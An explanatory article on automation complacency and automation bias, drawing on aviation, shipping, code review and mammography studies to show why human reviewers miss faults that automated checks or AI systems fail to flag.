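# Automation complacency and the replacement of human reviewers by AI: what happens when the usual reviewer is absent

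## Reviewers, automated checks and the ways a reviewer can be absent

Much skilled work takes effect only after a reviewer, a person who can stop or correct it, has examined it. For example, a radiologist rereads a colleague's scan, an engineer approves a change to a program before customers run it, and an official confirms a decision on a benefit claim. Machines now do a growing part of this checking. An automated check is software that examines work and flags, passes or blocks it. Automated checks range from cockpit alarms to AI systems that mark what looks wrong on a scan. An AI reviewer is an AI system that does checking a person used to do or would otherwise do.

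Automation complacency is the best-known hazard of this arrangement. People who work beside a machine that is usually right tend to watch it less than they should, so they miss its failures or notice them late. Psychologists first studied the problem among pilots and plant operators. It now concerns programmers, doctors and civil servants as well, because AI systems both produce work for them to review and review work in their place. Complacency is only one reason a review may not happen, and the remedies for it don't help when no human reviewer remains.

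### From author to effect

A change to a computer program goes through several steps before it affects users. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, the author writes the change and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it into the project's main copy. The author may be a person or a coding agent, an AI system that takes a goal in plain words, edits the files and runs the program itself. Automated tests then run the changed program on known inputs and report any wrong output. A reviewer reads the changed lines, asks questions, may require corrections, and approves the change. Someone then merges it, and it begins to affect the software's users. A medical scan goes through similar steps. A radiographer takes the image, software marks suspicious areas, a radiologist reads the image, and the clinic either calls the patient back or sends an all-clear.

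*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects as AI systems joined the reviewers. At first people reviewed the code with some help from simple bots. Then AI reviewers built on large language models (LLMs) began to read the changed lines and write comments. The newest AI reviewers are agents that fetch other parts of the project for context, run development tools and verify their findings before they comment. In projects that adopted AI gradually, or that went quickly to agents, reviews that an agent opened reached a decision faster than human-only reviews. Quality did not improve with speed, and most of the mixed human and AI patterns carried a higher risk of "review smells", which are signs of a weak process, such as a very large change or the same reviewer handling half of an author's work.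 Review smells don't measure how many faults were missed, and teams already tended to send agents the larger changes, so the comparison cannot show whether AI reviewers let more faults through.

Code review also serves purposes other than finding faults. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance among the other purposes of review. An automated check that takes over only the fault-finding does not serve these purposes, and a team that counts only escaped defects may not notice the loss for some time.

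### Four kinds of absence

An organisation can abolish the reviewer's post. Some of the programmers whose blog posts and forum threads Agarwal and colleagues analysed want this, because coding agents write code faster than people can read it. They would have AI reviewers read the code, or have the agent check its own work. In the public GitHub projects that the researchers sampled, however, the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written changes. Earlier research cited in the paper found that the developer who set the agent going was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written changes, against 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the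 author.

A reviewer can also stay in the role but stop checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes returned correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, often while highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others had evidence of it but misread it. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. A later auditor would find nothing amiss in such a review, because a named person had approved the work.

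In other cases review goes on as usual, but the one person who remembers why a rule exists or what a rare fault looks like is on leave or has left for good. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a slow version of this loss. The automated plants of the time depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and nobody could expect the next generation of operators to have those skills.

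The automated check can also be out of action. On August 16, 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet took off from Detroit without having extended its flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at low speed. It crashed, and 154 of the 155 people aboard died. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that accident investigators attributed the crash to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. They cited the take-off warning system, which was not working and gave no alarm, as a contributing factor. In a milder case, described in the *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976), radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The "display frozen" warning failed too, and the controllers' screens looked normal throughout.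 A failed alarm is silent, just as a working alarm is when nothing is wrong, so the people who rely on it have no cue to look harder.

### Complacency and bias

The study of complacency developed in aviation. In April 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which took confidential reports of hazards from pilots, controllers and anyone else, and received 1,464 in its first three months. Billings and colleagues, who ran it, already singled out the human problems of automation, including warning systems, for study. Their coding manual, as Prinzel quotes it, defined complacency as a self-satisfaction that can make people less watchful, because they assume without good reason that the system is working properly.

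That definition describes a state of mind, which is hard to establish from wreckage or a computer log. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gave a working definition with three parts, which Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) restate in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*:

- a human operator is monitoring an automated system;
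- the operator monitors it less often than some optimal or normative rate;
- performance fails as a result.

The last part is open to an objection. Some researchers hold that one can infer complacency only after an error, but Merritt and colleagues find this somewhat circular because it makes the supposed effect of complacency part of its definition. The alternative is to compare how much someone monitors with how much they should, regardless of the outcome. This seems the better test for reviewers, since a person who approves files without opening them is complacent even if every file is sound. But it requires someone to decide how much monitoring is enough. Turning away from a very reliable machine to do other work can be rational, and a reviewer who studies every trivial change wastes time needed for risky ones.

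Complacency is about how closely people watch a system. Automation bias is about how far they believe it: they give its output too much weight against other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) sets out the two errors that follow. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they act on the system's wrong advice. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked has made an omission error. One who orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it, when the image gave no reason to, has made a commission error. (Usage varies a little; Merritt and colleagues apply "omission" to a failure to act on an accurate signal.)

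Complacency and bias can be hard to tell apart in practice. The radiologist who missed the unmarked tumour may have looked and deferred to the software, or may barely have looked, and the patient's record would be the same either way. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They found both in experts as well as novices, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on seniority as a safeguard.

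### Counting what a check catches

A check's usefulness depends on three quantities. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a real problem. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the check catches, and specificity is the share of sound items that it correctly passes. Suppose 5 of 1,000 items are faulty, a prevalence of 0.5%, and the check has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It catches 4 of the 5 faulty items and misses 1. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 995 sound items, or about 50.

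| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound items | about 50 | about 945 | 995 |
| All items | about 54 | about 946 | 1,000 |

Only about one flag in thirteen points to a real fault, because sound items outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1 and even a small rate of false flags produces far more false flags than true ones. If 100 of the 1,000 items were faulty, the same check would catch 80 and wrongly flag 45, so nearly two flags in three would be right. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because the check gives the correct verdict on about 949 of the original 1,000 items, while passing every item would be correct for 995 and catch no faults.

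These numbers help explain some bad habits. A reviewer who works through the flags meets about twelve false alarms for every fault, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to neglect a useful aid. A reviewer who rereads the passed items has to go through some 946 of them to find one fault, and on most days will find none. The missed fault could lead to an omission error, and each of the 50 false flags could lead to a commission error.

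In the same example, if the human reviewer is absent, nobody sorts the flagged items, so the organisation must either hold up about 50 pieces of sound work or ignore the flags. If the automated check is missing instead, only the reviewer can catch the 5 faults, and he or she may be used to reading only flagged items. A second checker might find a fault that the first one missed, but if both tend to miss the same items, more faults will get past them than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

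### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators then have to monitor the machine and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. People do both jobs badly without practice.

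Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades with disuse. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. A once-skilled operator who has since only watched the machine may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use, and they lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job requires more skill than normal.

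Bainbridge cites vigilance research, going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. Operators also stop watching closely once the machine has run acceptably for a long time. A 1993 laboratory experiment produced this effect within twenty minutes. A worse problem is that the plant installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, who must now judge those decisions. The operator can at best say whether they look acceptable.

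*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on scattered studies, not an experiment, and some of it applies less well to review than to process control. A programmer or radiologist can usually spend another ten minutes on a doubtful item, but the operator of a runaway process can't. The paper's points about unused skill and about judging a machine that outperforms its judge apply to review almost unchanged. So does its warning that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Dissanayake and colleagues' observations support this warning, since the programmers they watched caught the visible failures but missed many of the silent ones. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may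 need the most spending on operator training.

### AI reviewers and the present evidence

An older alarm either sounds or stays silent, but an AI reviewer can deliver its verdict in fluent prose. Okumura (2026) argues in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that this fluency makes the advice seem more credible. An AI reviewer can also advise on many subjects in the same assured tone, so people who cannot check the advice independently can hardly tell good from bad.

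Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including those for medical diagnosis. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The report also cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Bengio and colleagues say research on such losses is at an early stage. How strong automation bias is and how long it lasts appear to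 depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Hardly any studies have followed people over years of working with these systems.

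## Why people stop watching automation that usually works

Bainbridge expected operators to stop watching a machine once it had run acceptably for long enough. A decade later, a group at the Catholic University of America tested the idea. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented the results in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. An earlier technical report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the method more fully.

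### The 1993 experiment

Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges for a pointer that had moved off centre. The first two tasks were always manual, but a computer program did most of the gauge monitoring. A pointer shifted sixteen times in each ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments. If the program detected the shift, a red light came on and the program reset the gauge within four seconds. If the program missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

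For one group, the program's reliability never changed. For half of these people it caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block, and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25%). For a second group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. (Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the lower level as 52%, which does not match 9 of 16.) Everyone had practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters told them that the program was not completely reliable, and that they should focus on steering and fuel but had to catch any faults it missed. After a hundred minutes spread over four sessions, the experimenters switched the program off for the last twenty to imitate a total failure.

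People whose program varied in reliability caught 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for people whose program was constant. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants had caught more than 70% of faults when they watched the gauges without a program. On these averages, the weaker of the two constant programs added almost nothing. It caught 56% of the faults and its users caught about a third of the rest, for a total of roughly 71%, which is about what people managed alone.

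Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the program caught 14 faults or 9. This is surprising because users of the worse program had seven chances in every block to see it fail, while users of the better one had only two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, and borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a fixed idea of a device when they first encounter it, and each similar encounter reinforces that idea. If a program's performance keeps changing, the idea never settles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that early interactions with newer systems strongly shape how people use them later.

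When the automation stopped, the constant group improved but did not reach the level of the variable group, although both had done equally well by hand at the start. Parasuraman and colleagues inferred that complacency could impair recovery from a total failure even if the automation had been at least 99% reliable. That may be true, but they tested no automation that was more than 87.5% reliable.

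### Where the attention goes

The published paper adds a second experiment, which brings the number of participants to 40. In this one, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all of the program's misses, whether its reliability was constant or variable. The pointers were evidently easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to steer and pump fuel.

This result underlies the attentional account of complacency. People with several tasks shift their attention from the one a machine seems to be handling to those that would suffer immediately from neglect. Gouraud and colleagues cite several eye-movement studies that support this account. Operators in those studies looked at the raw instruments less often under automation than under manual control. Incident reports also support it. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) recounts an analysis of 143 reports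 to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Failure to monitor was the main problem, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in December 1972. The crew were absorbed in a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

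The account fits less well with the finding that the variable group, despite its extra vigilance, steered and managed fuel as well as the constant group did. If people always used all of a fixed supply of attention, catching 82% of the misses rather than 33% should have worsened the variable group's performance on the other tasks. The constant group probably had spare attention that it did not use on any of the three tasks. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that such attention may go to unrelated thoughts, and describe a simulator study in which pilots who had nothing to do under high automation tended to think about other matters instead of planning the flight ahead. They leave open whether mind wandering causes complacency or results from it.

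Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. People who spend time with a consistent machine mostly learn to expect consistency, and the constant group's detection stayed low through a hundred minutes with the same program.

The automation in the experiment missed a fault every few minutes, and no airline would install equipment that unreliable. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, therefore made the automation fail only once. People with several tasks missed the failure more often than people who only monitored, and they were more likely to miss a late failure than an early one. De Waard and colleagues (1999) studied the same question in a driving simulator. Near the end of an uneventful automated drive, another car cut in ahead and the automation did not respond. About half the drivers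 failed to take over, though they had time to.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a loose cable.

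The cable to the GPS receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. For about 34 hours the autopilot steered by an estimate that slowly drifted from the ship's actual position, while the map on the console showed the ship exactly on its track.

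The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot could only agree with the console. The alarm they relied on had the same weakness. It sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres, but once the GPS had switched modes, both came from the same compass and speed readings. A separate radio-navigation receiver on board, the Loran-C, would have exposed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

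Several more warnings came that evening. The chief officer expected a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, saw a radar echo at about the right time and place, and took it for the buoy without seeing the buoy itself. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later explained that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report and did nothing. The depth alarm would have sounded in time if it had not still been at its harbour setting of zero.

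The sea was calm, the visibility was good and the watch was quiet, so competing tasks explain little of this. The NTSB, which cites the 1993 experiment, put more weight on the GPS's three and a half years of reliable service and on how convincing the map looked. It also used Wiener and Curry's term "primary/backup inversion", which means that people come to depend on an alarm meant as a backup and stop reading the instrument behind it. The NTSB saw the same inversion in the 1987 Detroit crash, where the crew apparently relied on the take-off warning instead of checking the flaps and slats themselves.

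### Rare faults are harder to find

The officers were also watching for something that hardly ever happened, and people are bad at that even without automation. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives these figures and lists many replications. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most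 Likely to Be Missed*.

The effect appears among professional searchers too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. These were seeded errors, used here to measure attention rather than to sustain it. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3% to about 1% of scans, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case as out of place. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

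The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues could not avoid this, because radiologists would immediately notice if half the patients in a clinic had cancer. They argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher when the patients seemed real, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

When targets are rare, people usually miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target and stop searching sooner. Other researchers have suggested that people press the key for "nothing there" out of habit. That can hardly explain why radiologists miss rare targets, since they have to write a report.

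Knowing how rare faults are doesn't stop people from missing them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal, knowing the proportion of each in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes made this slightly worse, because voting amplifies the more common answer, which here was wrong. The researchers also ran a field experiment on a commercial labelling platform. They kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but raised it to 50% among the practice items on which workers got feedback. Workers then missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the real work. How often people come across a fault therefore seems to matter more than how many faults there are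 in the work itself.

Automation makes this worse by removing most of the faults before a person looks. If 1,000 items contain five faults and an automated check catches four, about 0.1% of the items it passes are faulty, down from 0.5% before the check. At that rate, the game players missed most of what they were looking for.

### When skipping a check is rational

None of this means that everyone who skips a check is making a mistake. Checking takes time, and for a single item it is worth the time only if

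error rate × chance of catching the error × loss if it gets through > cost of checking.

Suppose 2% of an AI system's outputs contain an error, a reviewer who checks a faulty output catches the error half the time, a missed error costs $1,000, and each check takes $8 worth of time. The expected gain from a check is 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $10, so the reviewer should check. If the developer halves the error rate, the gain falls to $5, and the reviewer should stop. With these figures, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 1.6%.

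| | Error rate | Chance of catching it | Loss to whoever decides | Expected gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2% | 50% | $1,000 | $10 | $8 | Check |
| Improved system | 1% | 50% | $1,000 | $5 | $8 | Skip |
| Original system, reviewer bears a tenth of the loss | 2% | 50% | $100 | $1 | $8 | Skip |

In the last row, the error rate is back at 2%, but most of the loss falls on somebody else. Checking is still worthwhile for everyone taken together, but the reviewer spends $8 worth of time per item to avoid a personal loss of $1. A reviewer who skips 1,000 checks saves $8,000 worth of time and lets through ten catchable errors that cost $10,000. The error rate would have to reach 16% before checking was worth the reviewer's time. Pilots and ships' officers face the same dangers as their passengers, but a radiologist, programmer or benefits official usually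 does not bear the harm to the patient, user or claimant. Incentives explain only part of the problem, since the *Royal Majesty*'s officers were aboard and still did not check. The expected gain from checking falls further when a colleague will also look, which is one cause of social loafing.

It is also hard to judge whether checking is worth the effort, because the reviewer has to estimate the error rate, and the easiest evidence is the errors found so far. Someone who catches half of the errors in a system that is wrong 2% of the time will see a rate of 1%. If checking is worthwhile at 2% but not at 1%, they will stop when they should have continued. After that, they learn nothing more about the error rate, even if it rises. The low-prevalence effect makes the problem worse, because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so the benefit of checking falls faster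 than the error rate.

People do seem to reason roughly like this. Before their experiment with a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said that they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time. One described examining a system's work at first and then deciding, "Okay, I can offload this. Let it do it." But another admitted that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly", which does not sound like a deliberate calculation. People also look for checks that take less effort, though these are less likely to catch errors. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code which passes its tests is correct.

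### Is complacency a folk label?

If skipping a check can be sensible, "complacency" may be the wrong word for it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that the term explains nothing. Saying that an operator missed a signal out of complacency redescribes the miss in grander terms without breaking the behaviour into measurable parts. The claim also can't be disproved, because every missed signal seems to confirm it. Inquiries that use the label also tend to stop at the operator. On the *Royal Majesty*, that would mean overlooking a one-second alarm, a receiver out of sight of the console, and an autopilot that did not respond to a warning in its own data. The NTSB's finding of probable cause cites the officers' overreliance, but also the company's failure to train them and the deficient design of the bridge system.

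Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, made the more exact criticism that a missed signal does not prove complacency. Even a person who divides attention optimally between several instruments will still miss faults that come and go while they are looking elsewhere. Proving complacency requires comparing how often the operator looked with how often an ideal monitor would have.

The 1993 experiment made no such comparison, since the experimenters counted detections rather than glances and set no ideal rate of looking. In the simulation, a fault stayed on the gauge for ten seconds. If one glance were always enough to spot it, a person who looked every 30 seconds would catch a third of the faults, and one who looked every 12 seconds would catch about 83%. Those rates are close to the two groups' scores. But the right interval depends on how important the steering and fuel tasks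 were, and the experimenters had told everyone to focus on those.

*Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2008) replied to the folk-model charge by arguing that the field's concepts come from a large body of experiments, have their own measures, and make predictions that could turn out false. The 1993 experiment tested one such prediction, made beforehand, that constant reliability would lead to worse monitoring than variable reliability. It also answers part of Moray and Inagaki's point. The variable group caught far more failures and did no worse on the other tasks, so the constant group can't have been dividing its attention as well as possible. The eye-movement studies are weaker evidence than they seem here, because people who look less often than they would under manual control may still be looking as often as they should.

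Critics of the term "complacency" have the better argument when it is used to blame an individual after an accident and nobody has measured how often that person looked or should have looked. They also have some reason to doubt that complacency is a personality trait. Gawron describes a study of 40 students in which those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse than the others at monitoring an automated system. They were also worse at steering, and complacency scores correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The complacency questionnaire may measure general absent-mindedness as much as any attitude to machines.

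### A test with a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues' 2026 experiment shows how far the older findings carry over to AI. The 36 participants had to hand over working code written by an agent, and the instructions warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

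The result closest to the 1993 experiment came from the order of the tasks. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success was apparently enough to undo the effect of the failure. The sample was small, with only six people accounting for the 11 cases, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often at any point after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%), so any increase in attention after a failure was brief.

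Experience with AI agents made no difference to how many defects people caught, but programming skill did. The six beginners caught 17% of defects and the seven advanced programmers caught 57%, though these groups were small. The share caught also rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen the results of their first three tasks. Two in three of the agent's first attempts were faulty, so participants met errors far more often than most reviewers do. For that reason, the study probably overstates how well people catch defects in everyday review.

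The researchers also tried to detect good oversight with eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart rate and breathing, but neither reliably distinguished the defects people caught from those they missed. Apart from time on task, the clearest sign was the share of time spent without typing. This was 62% on tasks where participants caught the defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because those who caught it had stopped to read the code or think about the requirements. An employer who judged reviewers by their keystrokes would therefore have rated them lower on the tasks where they caught the defect.

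## Why people accept wrong advice and miss what the system does not flag

A person who hardly looks at the evidence will miss whatever the machine misses. Some people do look and still follow the machine when the evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both failures in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulation.

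The students steered, watched gauges and responded to events along the route. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The aid did not announce some events. Students who had only the gauges missed 3% of these events, and students with the aid missed 41%. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, its users took that action about 65% of the time.

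Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, also tested professional airline pilots, using a more realistic simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. When a false message warned of an engine fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the other instruments looked normal. Many later remembered a second sign of fire that had never appeared. A reviewer who says afterwards that the evidence supported the machine may therefore be sincerely misremembering it.

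*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid did not flag (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which makes sense if the two have different causes. People can learn to doubt a recommendation, but an omission error involves no recommendation. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a further experiment by the same group, traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to a mixture of overlooking other information and believing that the aid's judgement was better.

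### Wrong prompts on mammograms

In July 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a similar test with working professionals and a commercial product. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier summary of the same study, describes ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with AI prompts marking any region that the software scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose cases on which the software was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 normal scans.

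On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided (ten cancers) and 39% with AI (five or six).

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes this as a "32 percent higher" sensitivity for unassisted radiologists. The difference is 32 percentage points, and in relative terms unaided sensitivity was 82% higher. The figure compares the same ten radiologists in two rounds, with and without AI, and covers only cancers that the software missed, so it does not mean that radiologists in general find a third fewer cancers when they use AI.

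False prompts did less harm. On the 14 normal scans that the software had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. The radiology news site AuntMinnie shows one such scan, with a highest suspicion score of 35%, in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area on it alone, but only two did so with AI, perhaps because the low score reassured them.

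The eye-tracking data suggest that inattention was only part of the problem. Readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on the missed cancers with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On the wrongly marked normal scans, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. Taib and colleagues interpret the drop in fixations as reduced search effort. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, unless readers stopped looking where the tumours were. The fixation rate is averaged over the whole image, so it cannot show whether a reader looked at the tumour.

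The order of the rounds also makes the result harder to interpret. Everyone read unaided first, so a general drift towards calling fewer women back would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity even if the prompts had no effect. Drift probably does not explain the whole result, because readers' fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. Readers also had little experience with the software, so they may have used it differently from people who work with it every day.

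The study doesn't show whether AI support does harm overall, because that depends on how often the software misses a cancer. Suppose it marks 85 of every 100 cancers. A loss of 32 percentage points in sensitivity on the other 15 means about five fewer detections. The prompts would offset that loss if they raised readers' sensitivity on the marked cancers by about six points. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 paper in *Radiology*, found a net improvement in detection accuracy. With AI support, the radiologists in that paper also looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, as AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports. This is efficient when the software is right, but it leaves less chance of finding a cancer the software missed.

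Taib and colleagues advise software makers to minimise missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts, but to do so without adding prompts. This may be hard, because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the score at which the software marks a region, which adds prompts. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on scans with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on scans with none.

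An earlier experiment showed that long experience only partly protects against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a purported AI system. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), inexperienced radiologists graded almost 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and fewer than 20% when it was wrong. For radiologists averaging more than 15 years' experience, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. As one remedy, Dratsch proposed making users feel accountable for their own decisions (Medical Xpress, 2023).

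### Accountability for checking

Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, tested this idea in service work, such as customer support. They define AI complacency as an employee's tendency to "intentionally neglect validating" AI output even when it contains errors. The usual definition of complacency also covers lapses that people don't notice. They cite two lawyers who were fined for submitting court citations that an AI system had made up.

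In six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees, Le and Kunz found that people skipped validation mainly because they were not accountable for monitoring the AI's output. People without that accountability became more complacent and confirmed more false information, especially when tasks were complex or the workload was heavy. Complacency reduced people's willingness to oversee the AI more when their tasks depended on one another. Accountability for the work's outcome weakened the link between complacency and commission errors. Stated willingness to oversee is weaker evidence than a count of errors, because people who say they will check may not do so when they are busy.

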